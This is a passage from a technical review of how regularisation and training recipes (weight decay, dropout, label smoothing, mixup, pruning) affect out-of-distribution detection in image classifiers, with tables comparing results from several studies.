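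On WRN, the energy score had the lower FPR95 at every setting of weight decay and dropout. An engineer who changes a control should compare the scores again, especially on an architecture like DenseNet. The experiment included no feature-based scores, so it doesn't show whether a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis detector would have responded in the same way.

### Comparing networks of similar accuracy

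A network that classifies badly usually detects badly too. DenseNet with a dropout rate of 0.5 classified only 75.31% of ID images correctly, so its poor detection is weak evidence of how dropout affects a well-trained classifier. For a fairer comparison, this table lists only the settings whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the baseline's, using the accuracies above and the baselines from the comparison. Negative changes in FPR95 are improvements.

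| Network and setting | Change in accuracy | Change in FPR95, energy | Change in FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, early stopping | +0.02 | −0.46 | −1.88 |
| DenseNet, weight decay 0.001 | +0.59 | +9.08 | +8.21 |
| WRN, early stopping | +0.13 | +9.14 | +5.00 |
| WRN, weight decay 0.001 | +0.05 | −7.52 | −2.71 |
| WRN, weight decay 0.01 | −0.70 | −8.24 | −4.97 |
| WRN, dropout 0.3 | −0.64 | −6.31 | −4.01 |
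| WRN, dropout 0.4 | +0.34 | −7.34 | −5.51 |
| WRN, dropout 0.5 | +0.05 | −5.71 | −7.06 |

Two of the WRN accuracies are uncertain. For a weight decay of 0.001, accuracy is 93.91% in the energy results and 94.91% in the ODIN results. For a dropout rate of 0.3, it is 93.22% and 94.22%. Accuracy doesn't depend on the detection score, so each pair should agree, and a difference of exactly one point suggests a misprinted digit. For dropout, 94.22% seems more likely because it is close to the 94.20% at a rate of 0.4. If 94.91% is correct for weight decay, that setting improved both accuracy and detection on WRN, and an engineer who selects by accuracy would choose it over dropout.

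On WRN, dropout rates of 0.4 and 0.5 improved FPR95 by 5 to 8 points but changed accuracy by less than half a point, so better classification can hardly explain the improvement. On DenseNet, a weight decay of 0.001 made out-of-distribution detection worse even though accuracy went up.

The experiment has no suitable comparison for dropout on DenseNet, because even the lowest rate tested, 0.3, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Detection may have worsened because dropout changed the features in an unhelpful way, or because the network learned its task less well. Rates of 0.05 or 0.1 might have kept accuracy close to the baseline, and could have helped or harmed detection.

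However, lost accuracy does not fully explain the harm to detection, since controls with a similar effect on accuracy can differ considerably in how much they harm detection. DenseNet with a dropout rate of 0.3 had an accuracy of 90.05%, 1.5 points above the network with a weight decay of 0.1, but its energy FPR95 was 14 points lower. Raising the dropout rate from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced accuracy by another 7 points but barely changed ODIN FPR95, which went from 62.52% to 62.17%.

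### Related results and a better test

No one seems to have published a replication of this three-way comparison. The closest experiments test one control at a time, on other networks or with other scores.

Like Zhu and colleagues, Zhou found that a DenseNet with more weight decay classified better but detected out-of-distribution inputs worse. Zhou compared no decay with 0.0001, and Zhu and colleagues compared 0.0001 with 0.001. Zhou's detector was based on reconstruction, so the two results do not form a single curve, but Zhou's result makes it less likely that Zhu and colleagues' was an accident of one run.

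There is less evidence that dropout helps on WRN. Dropout raised energy AUROC by 2.1 to 2.4 points on Zhu and colleagues' WRN, but it slightly lowered softmax AUROC on real images in the ordinary ResNet-34 classifier that Hsu and colleagues tested. The dataset, the score, the dropout rate or the position of the dropout layer could explain the difference.

A ranking based on only two detection scores, energy and ODIN, may also fail to hold for other detectors, even on the same WRN. Krumpl and colleagues concluded from their ImageNet comparison that the match between a detector and a model's training matters as much as the choice of OOD data.

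A better test would train each setting several times. If FPR95 has a standard deviation of two points between runs, as it did for WRN with energy, about seven runs per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Testing the baseline and six other settings on two architectures would then take 98 training runs. Early stopping needs no extra runs, because the experimenter can compare the selected and final checkpoints of each baseline run.

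The experimenter should choose strengths of weight decay and dropout that give the networks similar ID accuracy, and include a setting with neither. Testing the two together would also be useful. Each improved WRN by a similar amount, but Zhu and colleagues report no network with both stronger weight decay and stronger dropout. If the two controls correct the same problem, combining them may add little.

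## Regularisation and detection in large sets of ImageNet models

Zhu and colleagues compared the controls on two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, using only energy and ODIN scores. Three larger studies use ImageNet and also include feature-based scores. The standard version of ImageNet, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Xiong and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time. Müller and Hein tested a grid of settings, which contains many pairs of networks that differ in only one setting. Krumpl and colleagues compared complete recipes that differ in several ways, so their results can link recipes to outcomes but cannot isolate the effect of a single control.

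### Weight decay in vision transformers

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested 296 vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Of these, 222 came from a public collection of networks trained on either ImageNet-1k or the much larger ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. These 222 networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.03 or 0.1, a dropout rate of 0 or 0.1, and augmentation (random changes to the training images) ranging from none to strong. Each was then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.03.

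A weight decay of 0.1 was extreme in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but it is much milder here because the learning rate during the first stage of training was 0.001 instead of 0.1. Under the update rule given earlier, each step shrinks the weights by 0.01% instead of 1%.

The OOD images came from *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023). Many common OOD sets for ImageNet contain pictures of ImageNet classes, so Bitterwolf et al. assembled NINCO, a hand-checked set, parts of which closely resemble the ID data. They also provided synthetic images, such as noise patterns, that any good detector should reject.

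For networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Müller and Hein report that the better maximum-logit detectors usually had smaller weight decay, no dropout and the higher fine-tuning rate. The three best networks with 16-pixel patches had all three, so this pattern alone doesn't show what weight decay contributed. Their detailed results include 13 pairs of networks at each fine-tuning rate that differ only in weight decay. Averaging over those pairs gives these FPR95 values:

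| Fine-tuning rate | Weight decay | Maximum logit, NINCO | Mahalanobis, NINCO | Mahalanobis, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 51.0% | 36.4% | 24.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 49.6% | 33.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 47.8% | 38.0% | 57.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 49.1% | 37.8% | 51.3% |

Smaller weight decay helped the maximum logit only at the higher fine-tuning rate, where it gave a lower FPR95 in 10 of the 13 pairs. At the lower rate, it gave a higher FPR95 in nine pairs. Both average differences are below 1.5 points, and each setting has only one run, so the effect of weight decay on this score is small and uncertain.

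The effect on the Mahalanobis score was much larger. At the lower fine-tuning rate, every network with a weight decay of 0.1 accepted at most 1% of the synthetic images. Eight of the 13 networks with a weight decay of 0.03 accepted more than 18%. At the higher rate, all the networks failed this test, which was meant to be easy, accepting between 27.5% and 83.1%. Some of the networks that failed had an ID accuracy above 84%, among the highest in the study, so high held-out accuracy did not rule out failure. The maximum logit rejected nearly all the synthetic images at every setting.

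Müller and Hein suggest that larger weight decay gives the features a useful structure during pretraining and that a small learning rate in fine-tuning preserves it. Their measurements before fine-tuning support the first claim. With the Mahalanobis score, larger weight decay gave a lower FPR95 on NINCO in all 13 pairs, with an average of 51.7%, against 70.2% for smaller weight decay. But before fine-tuning, even the networks with larger weight decay accepted 46% to 93% of the synthetic images. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate brought this close to zero, so it must have improved the features as well as preserving them.

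Neural collapse could explain why weight decay affects this score so much. Larger weight decay generally strengthens collapse, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class averages do relatively well on collapsed networks. Müller and Hein did not measure collapse, so this explanation remains a guess.

### When dropout helped

The same grid contains 26 pairs of networks that differ only in dropout. Its effect depended on how much augmentation the network had during pretraining. In this table, which averages the pairs, a negative change in FPR95 on NINCO means that dropout improved detection:

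| Augmentation | Pairs | Change in ID accuracy | Change in FPR95, maximum logit | Change in FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +2.6 | −6.5 | −8.1 |
| Light | 8 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Medium | 8 | −0.7 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Strong | 8 | −1.3 | +5.2 | +6.8 |

Dropout improved accuracy and both detection scores without augmentation, but with strong augmentation it made all three worse in all eight pairs. Augmentation already makes the training images harder to fit, so adding dropout probably left these networks underfitted. The smaller DenseNet in Zhu and colleagues' comparison may also have been underfitted.

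These results cannot separate the effect of dropout from that of stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random during training. Each model in the collection was trained either with both at a rate of 0.1 or with neither.

Hsu and colleagues suspected that dropout disturbs distances between features. The transformers fit that suspicion before fine-tuning, when dropout worsened the Mahalanobis score on NINCO in 12 of 13 pairs and raised average FPR95 from 53.7% to 67.1%. After fine-tuning, the average difference was less than one percentage point. An engineer who fine-tunes a downloaded network may therefore see little of the harm dropout did to its features during pretraining.

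Dropout sometimes also helped the Mahalanobis score reject synthetic images. With a weight decay of 0.03 and the lower fine-tuning rate, it helped in five of six pairs. In one of these, with medium augmentation, the share of synthetic images accepted fell from 47.5% to 0.6%. In the sixth pair, which had light augmentation, the share rose from 1.0% to 53.2%. Judging a setting by one network is risky when results vary this much.

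### The effect of the pretraining data

Müller and Hein found a different pattern in models trained only on ImageNet-1k. Settings that improved accuracy, including dropout and, to a smaller extent, stronger weight decay, also tended to improve detection with the maximum logit on NINCO. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88. This fits the dropout results above. ImageNet-1k has fewer images for a large network to learn from, so the network overfits more easily and has more to gain from regularisation.

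The Mahalanobis score still rejected synthetic images better with larger weight decay and a smaller fine-tuning learning rate. Many of the networks trained only on ImageNet-1k failed this test, with FPR95 above 65%, and some of the most accurate networks that failed had been trained with dropout and small weight decay. A distance-based detector could therefore accept noise as in-distribution even when the training settings raised accuracy and improved maximum-logit detection of near-OOD photographs.

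The remaining 74 networks started from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. The Mahalanobis score was nearly useless for these networks, with FPR95 commonly above 90%, and the maximum logit worked best. Accuracy generally predicted detection performance poorly. Weight decay varied only during fine-tuning, and only between 0.000001 and 0.0001, so this group gives little evidence about strong decay. The group also included "model soups", each made by averaging the weights of several networks fine-tuned separately from the same starting point. The soups had no consistent advantage over individual networks.

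Müller and Hein recommend pretraining on ImageNet-21k with larger weight decay, choosing the checkpoint with the best pretraining accuracy, fine-tuning at a small learning rate and scoring with Mahalanobis distance. Among models that followed the other recommendations, higher pretraining accuracy correlated with lower FPR95 on NINCO (rank correlation −0.72). Selecting by accuracy works here only after the other choices have excluded the networks that fail on synthetic images.

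### Changing one ingredient at a time

Torchvision, a widely used software library, offers two versions of many pretrained image classifiers. The newer ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet more accurately than the older one (80.9% against 76.2%) but is worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, with a maximum-logit AUROC of 72.8% against 83.0%. The newer training recipe adds several techniques at once, so comparing these two networks alone does not establish which technique is responsible.

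In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, adding one ingredient at a time to the older training recipe. Two of the ingredients, label smoothing and mixup, change the labels. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. In this study, mixup also includes CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

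The values below are means over three runs, and each AUROC is the average for near-OOD and far-OOD data:

| Change to the older recipe | ID accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Adjusted weight decay | 86.4% | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| 200 epochs instead of 100 | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Weight averaging | 86.4% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
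| Random erasing of image regions | 86.5% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Random image transformations | 87.0% | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.9% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Full newer recipe | 88.1% | 82.0% | 86.6% |

Label smoothing and mixup most clearly worsened detection with the maximum logit, although both slightly improved accuracy. (The main paper gives an AUROC of 84.00% for mixup, but its supplement gives that value for label smoothing and 85.09% for mixup.) CutMix alone lowered AUROC to 82.5%, while ordinary mixup at its default strength lowered it only to 86.5%.

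"Adjusted weight decay" means removing weight decay only from the normalisation layers, so the small change in maximum-logit AUROC doesn't show that the overall strength of weight decay is unimportant. Even this minor adjustment lowered nearest-neighbour AUROC by 0.9 points, more than label smoothing did. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

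Cheng and colleagues tested weight averaging only on pruned networks, but it seems to help a little without pruning. In the weight-averaging row, it raised maximum-logit AUROC on far-OOD data from 91.1% to 92.8% and left it almost unchanged on near-OOD data.

Doubling the length of training left both scores unchanged. This compares the final networks from two runs, so detection may still have peaked and declined during each run. But the result suggests that extra passes through the data alone do not harm the final network, at least on this dataset.

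Krumpl and colleagues list a few networks trained with the same method for different lengths of time, and longer training had mixed effects. With PixMix, an augmentation method, training for 180 epochs instead of 90 raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered average AUROC from 88.1% to 87.3%. With MoCo v3, which learns features without labels, training for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% and AUROC from 84.1% to 85.6%. After the shorter training, the MoCo v3 network was much less accurate than the PixMix network, so it may have needed more training.

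The effects of the other ingredients also vary between datasets. Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered maximum-logit AUROC by only about one point on CIFAR-100. The random image transformations raised it by more than four points on CIFAR-10 but had almost no effect on ImageNet-200.

### Why label smoothing harms the maximum logit

Without label smoothing, the training loss always rewards a larger lead for the correct class. With smoothing over 200 classes, the target is 0.9005 for the correct class and 0.0005 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal those targets, which happens when the correct logit leads every other logit by

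$$\ln\frac{0.9005}{0.0005} \approx 7.5$$

A larger lead for the correct logit now increases the loss, so training lowers that logit. Mixup has a similar effect because the model should not be fully confident in either class of a blended image. Xiong and colleagues prove that, in one training step from the same weights, both methods raise the maximum logit less than ordinary training does.

As with weight decay, smaller logits harm the maximum-logit score only if ID logits lose a larger proportion of their size than OOD logits. Suppose a training method reduces an ID image's maximum logit $s_i$ by a fraction $r_i$ and an OOD image's maximum logit $s_o$ by a fraction $r_o$. The new values are

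$$s_i' = (1-r_i)\,s_i, \qquad s_o' = (1-r_o)\,s_o$$

The ID image still scores higher only if

$$s_i > \frac{1-r_o}{1-r_i}\,s_o$$

If $r_i$ is 0.4 and $r_o$ is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, so the order stays the same only if the ID logit was originally at least 17% larger than the OOD logit. The more $r_i$ exceeds $r_o$, the more pairs change order and the lower the AUROC.

On ImageNet-200, label smoothing and mixup reduced the maximum logits of ID images proportionally more than those of OOD images. Random erasing and the image transformations barely changed the maximum logits of either group. These measurements fit the argument, but the argument does little more than restate them, since it doesn't explain why ID logits shrink more. The limit on the top logit's lead probably applies mainly to images that the network recognises easily, most of which are ID, and has less effect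 on OOD images whose maximum logits were already modest.

Xiong and colleagues offer a further explanation for mixup's effect on OOD detection. A trained network gives blended images maximum logits similar to those of OOD images, and the more evenly two images are mixed, the harder it is to tell the result from OOD data by this score. Training with mixup brings the scores of ID images closer to those of blended images, and so probably closer to those of OOD images too.

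If this is right, the amount of mixing should affect detection. Increasing the strength of ordinary mixup from its lowest to its highest setting did lower AUROC, from 86.5% to 81.8%. The pattern was less regular for label smoothing. AUROC was 84.0% at a smoothing strength of 0.1 and 84.7% at 0.5. It fell to 81.3% only at 0.95, where accuracy had also dropped to 75.3%.

### Retraining only the last layer

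The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed under label smoothing, which suggests that much of the damage lies in the last layer. AugDelete, a repair method proposed by Xiong and colleagues, therefore keeps the features fixed and retrains only that layer, without label smoothing, mixup or the other augmentations. The network processes the training images only once, to extract their features, and the retraining takes little compute.

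The table gives AUROC for the older and newer Torchvision ResNet-50. NNGuide is a score that combines energy with similarity to nearby training images.

| | Older | Newer | Newer, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| Energy | 82.7% | 52.9% | 81.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% |

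The newer network's energy score was barely better than chance, and retraining one layer recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Energy probably worsened more than the maximum logit because it depends on all 1,000 logits, and the many small ones count for more when the largest is not much larger than the rest. Retraining the layer also worked on transformers. For the newer ViT-B/16, it raised average maximum-logit AUROC from 75.9% to 85.9%, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 81.0%.

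A tenth of the training images was enough to produce most of the improvement. Fine-tuning the whole network for the same number of epochs took longer, lowered accuracy more and gave little or no further gain in detection.

But retraining the last layer did not bring NNGuide back to its former level, and on ImageNet-200 it recovered only 0.9 of the three points of maximum-logit AUROC lost to label smoothing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the features remain impaired. They also propose a revised form of mixup for training from scratch. On ImageNet-200 it reached an accuracy of 87.3% and an AUROC of 87.7%, slightly better than the AUROC of the older recipe.

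### Accuracy and detection across 56 recipes

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They include 15 adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them, 22 that differ in augmentation, seven that learned features by contrastive or self-supervised methods, and ten trained with improved recipes such as Torchvision's. Krumpl and colleagues tested each network with 21 detection scores on eight OOD sets, ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

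Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.082. Over the whole range it was 0.04, which hides both the rise and the fall.

The correlation of −0.082 understates the decline for a typical network because it pools separate results for each detector and OOD category, which vary widely. Averaging each network's results over detectors and OOD sets first gives a correlation of about −0.58 across the original network and the 26 more accurate ones, as calculated from the averages in the supplement. Only two of those 26 had a higher average AUROC than the original's 89.1%. The most accurate, the newer Torchvision network, had the second-lowest average of all 56 networks, at 74.3%.

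Even so, the decline doesn't show that higher accuracy causes worse detection. Accuracy and AUROC had no significant correlation within the augmentation, self-supervised and improved-recipe groups. The decline comes largely from differences between groups, since several accurate recipes with poor detection use mixup, CutMix or label smoothing. The rise is also weak evidence of a causal link, because it comes mainly from adversarial training, the only group with a significant correlation. As adversarial training became stronger, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 54.6% and average AUROC from 88.9% to 70.6%.

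The comparison also did not vary dropout or weight decay separately. An engineer can learn from it that a training recipe with higher accuracy may detect out-of-distribution inputs badly, but not how a particular weight decay would affect detection. A later section discusses what the accuracy correlation means for overfitting.

### How the result varies by detector

The rise was steep for maximum softmax probability and modest for nearest-neighbour distance. One reason is that the softmax score gives low values to ID images that the network misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues found that its AUROC averaged 90.7% with only correctly classified ID images and 67.7% with only misclassified ones. If those two values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 76% would raise overall AUROC by 3.7 points. The nearest-neighbour score would gain only 0.8 points, because its two values, 89.1% and 84.0%,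 are closer. GRAM, which compares patterns of activation across many layers with those of the training data, would gain nothing.

The fall at high accuracy was largest for detectors that reshape the activations before computing an energy score. ReAct, for example, caps unusually high activations, which are more typical of OOD inputs in networks trained with the original recipe. The newer Torchvision recipe produces feature vectors that are on average about a third as long as the original network's, with far more entries close to zero.

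Krumpl and colleagues measured the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images, using iNaturalist photographs as the OOD set. With ReAct, this share rose from 16.8% for the original network to 40.5% with mixup, 58.5% with CutMix and 88.6% with the newer Torchvision recipe. With the maximum logit, it rose from 30.6% for the original network to 77.5% with the newer recipe, so ReAct did better than the maximum logit on the original network but worse on the newest.

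GRAM's average AUROC across the 56 networks was only 1.7 points below its value on the original network. Not every logit-based score declined with accuracy. GEN, which uses all the softmax probabilities, barely fell, and KL matching, which compares them with the typical probabilities for each class, did not fall at all. Xiong and colleagues likewise reported similar AUROCs for GEN on two Torchvision ResNet-50s, 83.3% on the older one and 82.5% on the newer one.

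Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each source. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, the particular combination of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors did poorly, the combination's share rose to about a third.

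## Proposed causes of the late decline in detection

Two groups found that detection can get worse late in training while classification still improves, and they propose different causes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical training images, which a network learns last. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to weak features that ID and OOD images share. Both groups tested their explanations, but neither test is conclusive.

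### Learning atypical images

Zhu and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 training images that their network still misclassified at epoch 60. These images lay close to the boundaries between classes and often looked unusual for their class. Networks tend to learn typical images first, so much of what this network learned over the last 40 epochs probably came from the unusual ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that fitting the unusual images makes the features more varied and the network more confident about OOD images.

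The training loss helps explain why a few images could matter so much at this stage. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is $p-1$. Its size is 0.95 for a misclassified image with $p = 0.05$, which is 950 times the 0.001 for a well-learned image with $p = 0.999$.

Suppose a network recognises dogs by their fur, snout and legs, and one training photograph shows a curled-up dog with only its fur visible. To classify it correctly, the network may have to assign a high dog logit to fur alone, and unfamiliar furry animals would then get a high dog logit too. If atypical images harm detection this way, the effect should be largest for near-OOD detection.

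Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the false positive rate for data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, and their method lowers that bound. But the proof assumes a link between the atypical ID images and the boundary with OOD data, so it is not independent evidence for the hypothesis.

### Fine-tuning on typical or atypical images

To test the hypothesis directly, Zhu and colleagues ranked training images by their loss at epoch 60. They then fine-tuned the epoch-60 network on either a small typical set or an equally small atypical set. On CIFAR-10, the network had classified all the typical images correctly, but only 3.5% of the 200 atypical images and 16.8% of the 500. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

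| Network | Images | FPR95, typical | FPR95, atypical | AUROC, typical | AUROC, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | 200 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-101 | 350 | 52.8% | 55.1% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| DenseNet-101 | 500 | 58.7% | 59.3% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| WRN-40-4 | 200 | 59.9% | 66.4% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| WRN-40-4 | 350 | 65.5% | 68.6% | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| WRN-40-4 | 500 | 52.3% | 66.8% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

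On CIFAR-100, with sets of 500 to 1,000 images, the typical sets had an FPR95 0.5 to 6.9 points lower and an AUROC 1.4 to 5.3 points higher. The best evidence for the hypothesis is that, across the two datasets, typical images had the better FPR95 in all 12 comparisons and the better AUROC in 11, with one tie.

However, the gaps for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 are small. The largest difference in FPR95 is 2.3 points, and the ordinary network's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

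A bigger problem is that fine-tuning on typical images also seems to have harmed detection. The finished DenseNet had an average FPR95 of 42.7% in the main experiments. If the fine-tuning test used the same OOD sets, fine-tuning on typical images raised FPR95 by 10 to 17 points, and using atypical images instead raised it by at most about two more. Most of the harm would then come from fine-tuning on a few hundred images, whether typical or atypical.

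Atypical images also produce large gradients, while typical images produce small ones because they have almost no loss left. The atypical sets may have done more harm simply because they moved the weights further. A better test would continue training from epoch 60 on the full dataset without the atypical images, and compare the result with leaving out the same number of random images. If atypical images cause the late decline, it should mostly disappear when they are left out.

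### How Unleashing Mask works

Unleashing Mask tries to make a trained network forget atypical training images without identifying them. It fine-tunes the network until its training loss $\ell$ rises to about $\hat\ell$, the average loss of a copy with a small random share of the weights in every layer set to zero. Zeroing about 0.5% to 3% of the weights worked well.

The fine-tuning objective is

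$$L_{\text{UM}} = |\ell - \hat\ell| + \hat\ell$$

If the finished network has a training loss of 0.02 and the damaged one has a loss of 0.30, the objective starts at 0.58 and reaches its minimum of 0.30 when $\ell = 0.30$. Each step raises the training loss when it is below that level and lowers it as usual when it is above. Ishida and colleagues proposed an objective of the same form in 2020, but the user chooses the target level in theirs, while the random mask sets it here.

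Masks are used because a slightly damaged network should misclassify atypical images first. When Zhu and colleagues inspected misclassified ImageNet photographs, light damage had mainly caused errors on images with unclear outlines and busy backgrounds. Heavier damage also caused errors on simple images with clear outlines and plain backgrounds. Removing the smallest weights instead of random ones did not separate typical from atypical images well.

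But a higher average loss could also come from slightly lower confidence on every image, not just from atypical images. An average of 0.1 over 1,000 images could mean that 50 images have a loss of 2 and the rest have none, or that every image has a loss of 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90 for the correct class. Raising the loss most strongly affects the images that the network already fits worst, which makes the first outcome more likely. Still, an improvement in detection could come partly from lower confidence on all images, so the method's success is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis.

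### Gains and costs of Unleashing Mask and UMAP

UMAP, the pruning variant, has the same target loss but leaves the weights unchanged. It learns a score for every weight and switches off those with the lowest scores. An engineer can compute detection scores with the pruned network and classify with the full one, so accuracy stays the same, at the cost of a second pass through the network. The results with the energy score, averaged over the OOD sets, were:

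| Network and ID data | FPR95, original | FPR95, Unleashing Mask | FPR95, UMAP | AUROC, original | AUROC, Unleashing Mask | AUROC, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 42.7% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 92.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| WRN-40-4, CIFAR-10 | 58.5% | 40.4% | 50.2% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 74.1% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| WRN-40-4, CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 74.3% | 68.2% | 74.0% | 76.1% | 77.4% |

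On CIFAR-100, Unleashing Mask reduced WRN's accuracy from 75.0% to 59.1%, a larger drop than DenseNet's ten points. Because each class has only 500 training images, many of them may be useful examples that few others resemble, so forgetting them lowers accuracy substantially.

Fine-tuning with Unleashing Mask doesn't need to take long. On WRN with CIFAR-10, it gave an FPR95 of 36.2% after 20 epochs, better than the 40.4% after 100 epochs, though accuracy was slightly lower (92.0% vs. 92.7%).

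Zhu and colleagues also applied both methods to a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. With the energy score, average FPR95 fell from 57.5% to 47.3% using Unleashing Mask and to 55.0% using UMAP. With ODIN, it fell from 51.3% to 42.8% using Unleashing Mask and to 40.9% using UMAP. However, on the textures OOD set, UMAP raised the energy score's FPR95 from 49.6% to 64.1%.

Near-OOD results fit the hypothesis less well. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Unleashing Mask lowered DenseNet's AUROC from 75.3% to 66.1% and WRN's from 77.5% to 63.9%. UMAP lowered WRN's further, to 60.8%. If learning an unusual dog makes a network accept other furry animals, forgetting that dog should improve detection here. The methods may have removed ordinary knowledge of the CIFAR-100 classes as well. But on CIFAR-10, where accuracy hardly fell, Unleashing Mask still mainly improved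 far-OOD detection.

UMAP also had a lower FPR95 than ordinary pruning, which removes weights but is not designed to raise the loss. The target loss therefore seems to improve detection beyond the effect of removing weights.

### Features shared by ID and OOD images

Cheng and colleagues propose that large networks keep learning after they fit the training data, and that much of what they then learn is weak, noisy patterns that also occur in OOD images. Each pattern helps classification a little. For example, images of one class might be slightly more likely to have bright backgrounds, but an unfamiliar image can have a bright background too.

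The first piece of evidence comes from WideResNet-28 networks of different widths. As width increased, test accuracy rose steadily, while AUROC rose and then fell. This fits the explanation, since a wider network has room for more weak features. But a wider network can also fit atypical images more easily, so the result doesn't favour either hypothesis.

The second experiment used pruning. Cheng and colleagues trained a network, removed the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained again. Nine rounds remove about 87% of the weights, since $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$. The late decline weakened as they removed more weights, up to a point, but too much pruning lowered AUROC.

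With the softmax score on CIFAR-10, pruning alone gave these results:

| Network | AUROC, full | AUROC, pruned | FPR95, full | FPR95, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.6% | 92.9% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 91.2% | 93.4% | 46.2% | 41.6% |

Removing weights at random made detection worse. Continuing from the trained weights after each pruning round, instead of resetting them, also worked less well. Three methods that prune during training raised ResNet-18's AUROC to between 92.1% and 93.1%. Their accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, compared with 95.0% for the full network.

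Cheng and colleagues then compared final-layer features for CIFAR-10 and LSUN images. Most features had similar values for both datasets in the full network, and the values differed more in the pruned network. This is the most direct evidence for shared features, but it comes from one batch of images per dataset.

Pruning with weight averaging also improved detection, but without the accuracy loss of Unleashing Mask. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour FPR95 fell from 69.7% to 58.0% and accuracy changed from 75.8% to 76.1%. Detection can therefore improve without removing knowledge that helps a network classify. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 pruned by 80% gained 0.1 to 1.1 points of AUROC with the energy score and 1.5 to 2.7 with the maximum logit.

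### A Gaussian model of shared features

Cheng and colleagues support their explanation with a simple model. Each input has one special feature $x_1$, which distinguishes ID from OOD data, and $d$ weak shared features. An ID input has a class $y$ of either $+1$ or $-1$. Its special feature has mean $y$ and each shared feature has mean $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is small. For an OOD input, the special feature has mean 0, but the shared features have mean $\eta$ or $-\eta$, as in an ID input. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

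The most accurate classifier for the ID data is

$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

The sign of $f$ gives the class and its magnitude $|f|$ is the detection score. With $\sigma = 1$ and $v = 1 + d\eta^2$, the output for an ID input of class $+1$ has mean $v$ and variance $v$. Accuracy is therefore $\Phi(\sqrt{v})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. For an OOD input whose shared features point the same way, the output has mean $v - 1$ and variance $v$.

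The paper plots the share of OOD inputs with $|f|$ above a fixed threshold, which rises sharply as $d$ grows. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. An ID output is larger in magnitude than an OOD output exactly when their sum and difference have the same sign, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b) + \Phi(-a)\,\Phi(-b), \qquad a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2v}}, \quad b = \frac{2v-1}{\sqrt{2v}}$$

The table uses $\eta = 0.01$, as Cheng and colleagues do, and a threshold of 2 for the last two columns.

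| Shared features | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | OOD inputs above 2 | ID inputs above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 4.6% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 66.6% | 89.5% | 25.7% | 50.2% |
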